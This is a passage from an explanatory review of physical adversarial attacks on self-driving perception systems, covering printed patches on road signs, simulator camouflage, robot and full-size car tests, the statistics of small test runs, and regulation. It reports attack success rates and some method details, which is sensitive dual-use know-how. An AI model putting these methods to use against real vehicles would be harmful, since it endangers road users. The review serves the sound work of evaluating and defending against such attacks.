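| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% |

The simple test greatly overstated the danger. It also predicted poorly which signs were most vulnerable, so scaling down its results by a constant factor wouldn't correct them. Lighting mattered more than tilt. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack success rate by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

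They conclude that patches threaten road signs less than researchers had believed, but that conclusion depends on patch size. Two 10-by-20-inch patches, which cover about as much area as Eykholt's stickers, succeeded against each of the three ordinary detectors on more than 80% of real signs.

Even this benchmark only approximates a printed patch. The designers photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a patch, and compared the photographs with their own pasted versions. The colours typically differed by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than three times the usual pixel budget of 8/255. The designers didn't test whether the printed patches fooled a detector as often as the pasted ones.

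Yuan and Zhang (2026) did make that comparison with a classifier in *AdvScene*. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they also produced two digital versions from the same camera position. In one, they pasted on the patch, adjusting its shape for the view. For the other, they built a three-dimensional model of the scene from ordinary photographs and attached the patch to the object's surface in the model. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

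| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Patch in 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All photographs | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Close up and from the side, tests with a digitally pasted patch suggested a serious threat, but the printed patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch can keep an appearance that a real one loses at a steep angle. From the front, the printed patch was more effective than the pasted one at every distance. A digital test can therefore overstate or understate the threat, and an average over all views hides both errors.

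The same caution applies to the three-dimensional model. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement with the physical tests, but this figure compares only the overall averages. Beyond three metres, the model overstated the success rate by 17 points when the camera faced the object, and cars have to read signs from much farther away than that. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the model matter more when the object covers few pixels.

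### Simulators and scale models

A simulator lets a tester repeat the same approach in different weather or from a slightly different angle. CARLA, the most common one in this field, is free and open-source. But its scenes are invented, and researchers choose what to put in them. For example, Zhu and colleagues used trucks as targets in their CARLA tests because flat, regular patches fit flat surfaces best.

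In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a camouflage pattern in the CARLA driving simulator and then applied it to a physical model. They designed the pattern against four detectors at once, using 60 simulated locations, and tested it at 20 others. The 20 test locations, combined with four kinds of light, eight distances, six heights and 36 directions, allow 138,240 different views, which is too many to photograph with a real car.

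They then printed the pattern on matte film, covered a 1:18 model car with it, and photographed the car from various angles and distances. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

| Detectors | Simulator | 1:18 model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four used in the design | 76.8% | 65.7% | 11.1 points |
| Convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% | 9.3 points |
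| Vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% | 9.4 points |

Most of the effect survived, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the simulator's graphics. Liu's group attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. The group reports the success rates without the number of photographs, so the precision of the drop is hard to judge. With 100 photographs, chance alone could shift a rate of 70% by about nine points either way, and with 1,000 by about three.

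Using a model car also changes the test conditions. At 1:18 scale, a car 4.7 metres long shrinks to 26 centimetres. With the camera 2.2 metres away, the model appears as large in the image as a real car 40 metres away, but there is much less air, dust and glare in between. A printing error of one millimetre on the model corresponds to 18 millimetres on a real car.

Researchers can use small self-driving vehicles to measure how an attack affects steering. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) used low-cost robots that follow a track at one to two metres per second. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. Each attack was tested in ten trials, with the lighting kept within 5%. The steering figures below are average differences from normal driving, in the robot's own units.

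| Condition | Change in steering | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | |
| FGSM, in software | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| PGD, in software | 0.419 | 68.5% |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | 75.4% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.274 | none |

PGD seems to do more harm than the projector, but the comparison is not fully direct because the PGD program ran on the robot's own computer and made each frame take about 35 times as long to process. The slowdown probably explains little of the steering change, since delaying the frames had a much smaller effect.

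The PGD settings are a bigger problem. The budget was 1 in the network's rescaled units, or about 57 brightness levels, seven times the usual eight. PGD took only ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each value by at most a tenth of the budget from its random starting point. Most of the perturbation was therefore random noise, and a better-tuned attack might have done more damage. The projector showed plain lane lines rather than an optimised pattern.

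Unlike the physical attacker, the PGD attacker has already broken into the vehicle's software. With that access, replacing the steering command directly changed the steering by 0.723. Nguyen and colleagues note that they didn't test whether anyone could reproduce the pixel changes physically.

### Full-size cars

A test on a real car doesn't always test a physical attack. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) drove an Audi Q8 through three junctions while onboard models predicted its path. They used PGD to change the models' input, 97 numbers describing the car's motion, the lane and the ten nearest road users. The attack moved the end of the predicted path by up to about eight metres, although the predictions were very accurate without it.

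For safety, Mohan and colleagues never connected the predictions to the car's controls, so the test can't show whether the car would have left its lane or corrected itself. The attack also bypassed the camera. It could change every number on the list by up to 0.05, whatever the unit, which is five centimetres for a position in metres but almost three degrees for an angle in radians. No object placed in the street would produce exactly this set of errors.

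*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a simpler test. The researchers filmed from a car as it approached a person with a printed A4 patch on the chest, then repeated the test with a blank sheet of paper. The detector found the person with the blank sheet at over 90% confidence but missed the person with the patch. The researchers caution that they couldn't strictly control the conditions.

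The blank sheet is an important control, because detectors also miss ordinary objects, as they did with many of Lu's unaltered stop signs. Yuan and Zhang therefore subtract the failure rate without a patch from the rate with one:

attack gain = failures with the patch − failures without it

If a detector misses a distant sign 72% of the time without a patch and 75% of the time with one, the patch adds only three percentage points to the miss rate. The 75% figure alone would make the attack look highly successful.

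Tests on production cars give the most realistic results, but they also produce the fewest. Wang and colleagues ran their car-park tests only between one and four o'clock to keep the light steady, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux on a light meter. The car park's speed limit restricted them to 5 mph. They did three runs per combination. More than 30 would have let them calculate more statistics, but they say that many weren't feasible.

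### What three runs can show

Suppose an attack has the same chance p of succeeding on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% bound. If the true rate were higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

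| Runs, all failures | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations that Wang's group tested, but the true success rate for each of those combinations could still be as high as 63%. For the two combinations where the attack succeeded in all three runs, the true rate could be as low as 37%, despite the reported 100%.

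Pooling the 84 failures across the 28 combinations would put the success rate below 3.5%, assuming that the chance of success is the same in each. The chances clearly differ, since two other combinations succeeded every time. An attack that works half the time on one particular car would fail three times in a row one time in eight, so it could be among the 28.

Showing that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs with no successes, or 473 runs if one succeeds. At about 22 seconds each, 299 runs take nearly two hours of driving. Allowing two more minutes per run to turn round and reset the test brings the total to about 12 hours, or four of the three-hour afternoons that Wang's group used. Testing all 30 combinations would take about 120 afternoons.

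Even 299 runs would cover only one sticker on one sign in sunshine. Ten stickers, three kinds of weather, three light levels and three speeds make 270 combinations, or 80,730 runs at 299 each. The runs also have to be independent, but repeats on the same afternoon share the same sun, print and camera, so they may all fail for a reason that would be gone the next morning.

### Why there is no physical robust accuracy

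Robust accuracy depends on the worst change in an agreed set. RobustBench can rank models because everyone who uses it uses the same images and the same limit on how much they can be changed. Physical testers have not agreed on a set of changes. *REAP* measures patches in inches, Yuan and Zhang usually cover 20% of the object, and Liu and colleagues repaint the whole car. Testers would also have to agree on which distances, speeds and weather to include, and whether to allow lasers and projectors.

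Even with an agreed set, testers would need a way to search it, and no program can compute a gradient through a printer, a street and a camera. Researchers instead use a substitute they can differentiate, such as the patch adjustment in *REAP* or Liu's program for drawing the car. The search finds the worst pattern for the substitute, which may not be the worst one on the road. Xu's group came closer by using a real printer and camera during the search, but that took twelve prints per image for a single camera position.

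A commercial car gives an attacker even less information. Its software is secret, and its display doesn't show how close the system came to a mistake, so each drive shows only whether the attack worked. Square Attack also works without gradients, but it can use small changes in a model's scores over thousands of attempts.

Physical tests also lack an exact comparison. In a digital test, the attacked image and the original differ only by δ. Two drives past a sign differ in many small ways, so a single success or failure may have nothing to do with the sticker. Testers can average out these differences with more runs, but that adds to the expense.

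Physical testers can report only the success rate of a particular attack in stated conditions. Like accuracy under PGD, this rate can prove that a system is vulnerable but not that it is safe. Accuracy under PGD at least applies to a fixed set of changes, so another researcher can try to lower it with a better attack.

### Repeating someone else's attack

Other researchers often can't repeat a physical attack exactly. Wang's group tried three attacks on cars, none of which had published code, so it rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original researchers. The copies of Eykholt's and Jia's attacks came close to the published success rates, but the copy of Zhao's reached 84.5% instead of the published 60.5%. Wang's group thinks the gap most likely came from differences in settings and in the photographs used to design the patterns. When a rebuilt attack fails on a car, it is hard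 to tell whether the car resisted it or the copy was poor.

Published code helps others reproduce an attack, but it is not always enough. Hamon and Junklewitz, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, an attack that designs stickers for road signs. The paper left out some settings, and they had to fix faults in the code. Their version then succeeded in 75.4% of simulated views, close to the 77.5% from the original code. When they replaced the simulated changes of view and light with a different set, success fell to 55.0%, because the attack had partly adapted to the conditions its designers chose.

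In another digital test, Hamon and Junklewitz combined a slightly rotated patch and a colour error with changes in brightness, saturation and perspective. The attack's success rate fell from 70% to between 7% and 18%, depending on the direction of the changes. They also printed patches and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. There, a small movement of the camera could determine whether the attack worked. They never produced reliable patches, and concluded that such attacks would take considerable money and skill on a real road.

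This evidence comes from two people with limited time who tried one attack on one small classifier. Other groups have made physical attacks work, including the two on a commercial car. But anyone who estimates the risk from published success rates should allow for how much expert work those attacks took.

### What regulators ask for

UN Regulation No. 155, the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect it, and test the protection before approval. Its list of example threats includes tampering with what a sensor measures, such as holding a magnet to a sensor in the gearbox. It doesn't prescribe a test with altered road signs or set a maximum success rate for attacks.

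Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly names adversarial examples and requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against them where appropriate. But Article 2 exempts AI in vehicles that need type approval (the official approval of a vehicle model before sale) from most of the Act, including Article 15. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules under the vehicle laws.

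ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, is voluntary, so it can't by itself require manufacturers to run any test. The 2025 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines and classifies attacks, including physical ones, but doesn't require manufacturers to do anything.

None of these four texts requires a physical adversarial test. A rule that did would have to specify the stickers, distances, weather and number of runs. Hamon and Junklewitz write that researchers still have to develop a standardised process for evaluating physical attacks.
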